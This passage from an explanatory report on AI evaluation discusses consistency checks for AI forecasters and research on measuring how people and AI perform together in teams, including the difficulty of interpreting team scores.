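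Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It was more consistent on the checks it was built to pass, but not reliably more accurate. So if developers trained models to pass these checks, a good result could become poor evidence of accuracy.

Consistency checks are most useful when the outcome is years away, because they can expose errors before anyone knows the answer. Paleka and colleagues made 3,000 checks from questions about events up to 2028. More recent work applies similar checks to facts and concepts. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) checks whether a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that dogs are mammals also accepts that a golden retriever is a mammal. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are consistent across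 several tasks about the same concept.

Someone still has to confirm that the questions are related in the way the rule assumes. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword questions and checked the results by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs could plausibly describe different events. If a pair does, an apparent contradiction between the model's answers would be the evaluator's mistake.

### Measuring people and AI together

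Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should focus less on whether AI can beat people and more on what people can achieve with it. They think contests between people and AI encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and neglect abilities such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping a person learn. They would still test AI on its own as a cheap first screen, and save studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release.

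Their best evidence shows that an AI's performance on its own doesn't predict its performance in a team. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI wasn't always the best partner, because people struggled to predict when it would be wrong. In a study by Chen and Chan, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the drafts, experts did worse, because they stayed too close to its text. Woelfle and colleagues found that people and AI together reached 89–96% accuracy at assessing systematic reviews, better than either alone. But a review by Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

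Most of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and a partnership that helped then may not help with a much stronger model. The evidence also supports the case for measuring teams more strongly than it supports the economic argument, because Kulveit and colleagues give little direct evidence that different benchmarks would lead companies to build different products.

A team's score is hard to interpret without separate scores for the person and the AI. Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of tasks right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the two together get 75%. Working with the AI raised the person's score by 15 points, but the team did 5 points worse than the AI alone. The first study that Kulveit and colleagues propose would measure people, AI, and teams separately. Software developers would work on real programming problems alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately,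 and the AI would also attempt the problems alone. The researchers would record how often the developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test the developers' unaided skills before and after.

One objection to testing models with human users is that recruiting people takes much longer than running a benchmark. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared testing platforms and AI models that imitate human users, but concede that such models probably underrepresent the fatigue, bias and variety of real people. Participants also differ in how well they work with AI, so researchers have to measure that skill or they may mistake a better group of users for a better model. Others object that judgments of good collaboration are subjective. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can combine questionnaires with observable results, such as how many errors a team catches.

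Team evaluation can measure whether human supervision still improves the result, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding a correct answer. If neither the person nor the AI can recognise a mistake, their joint work still needs an independent check, such as a proof checker or a real outcome.

Forecasting would be a good place to measure this, because forecasts can be checked against what happens and, as Telling the Future notes, top human forecasters already use AI in their research. The Metaculus comparison may therefore partly be one between people using AI and AI alone. In 2025, Pros told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.
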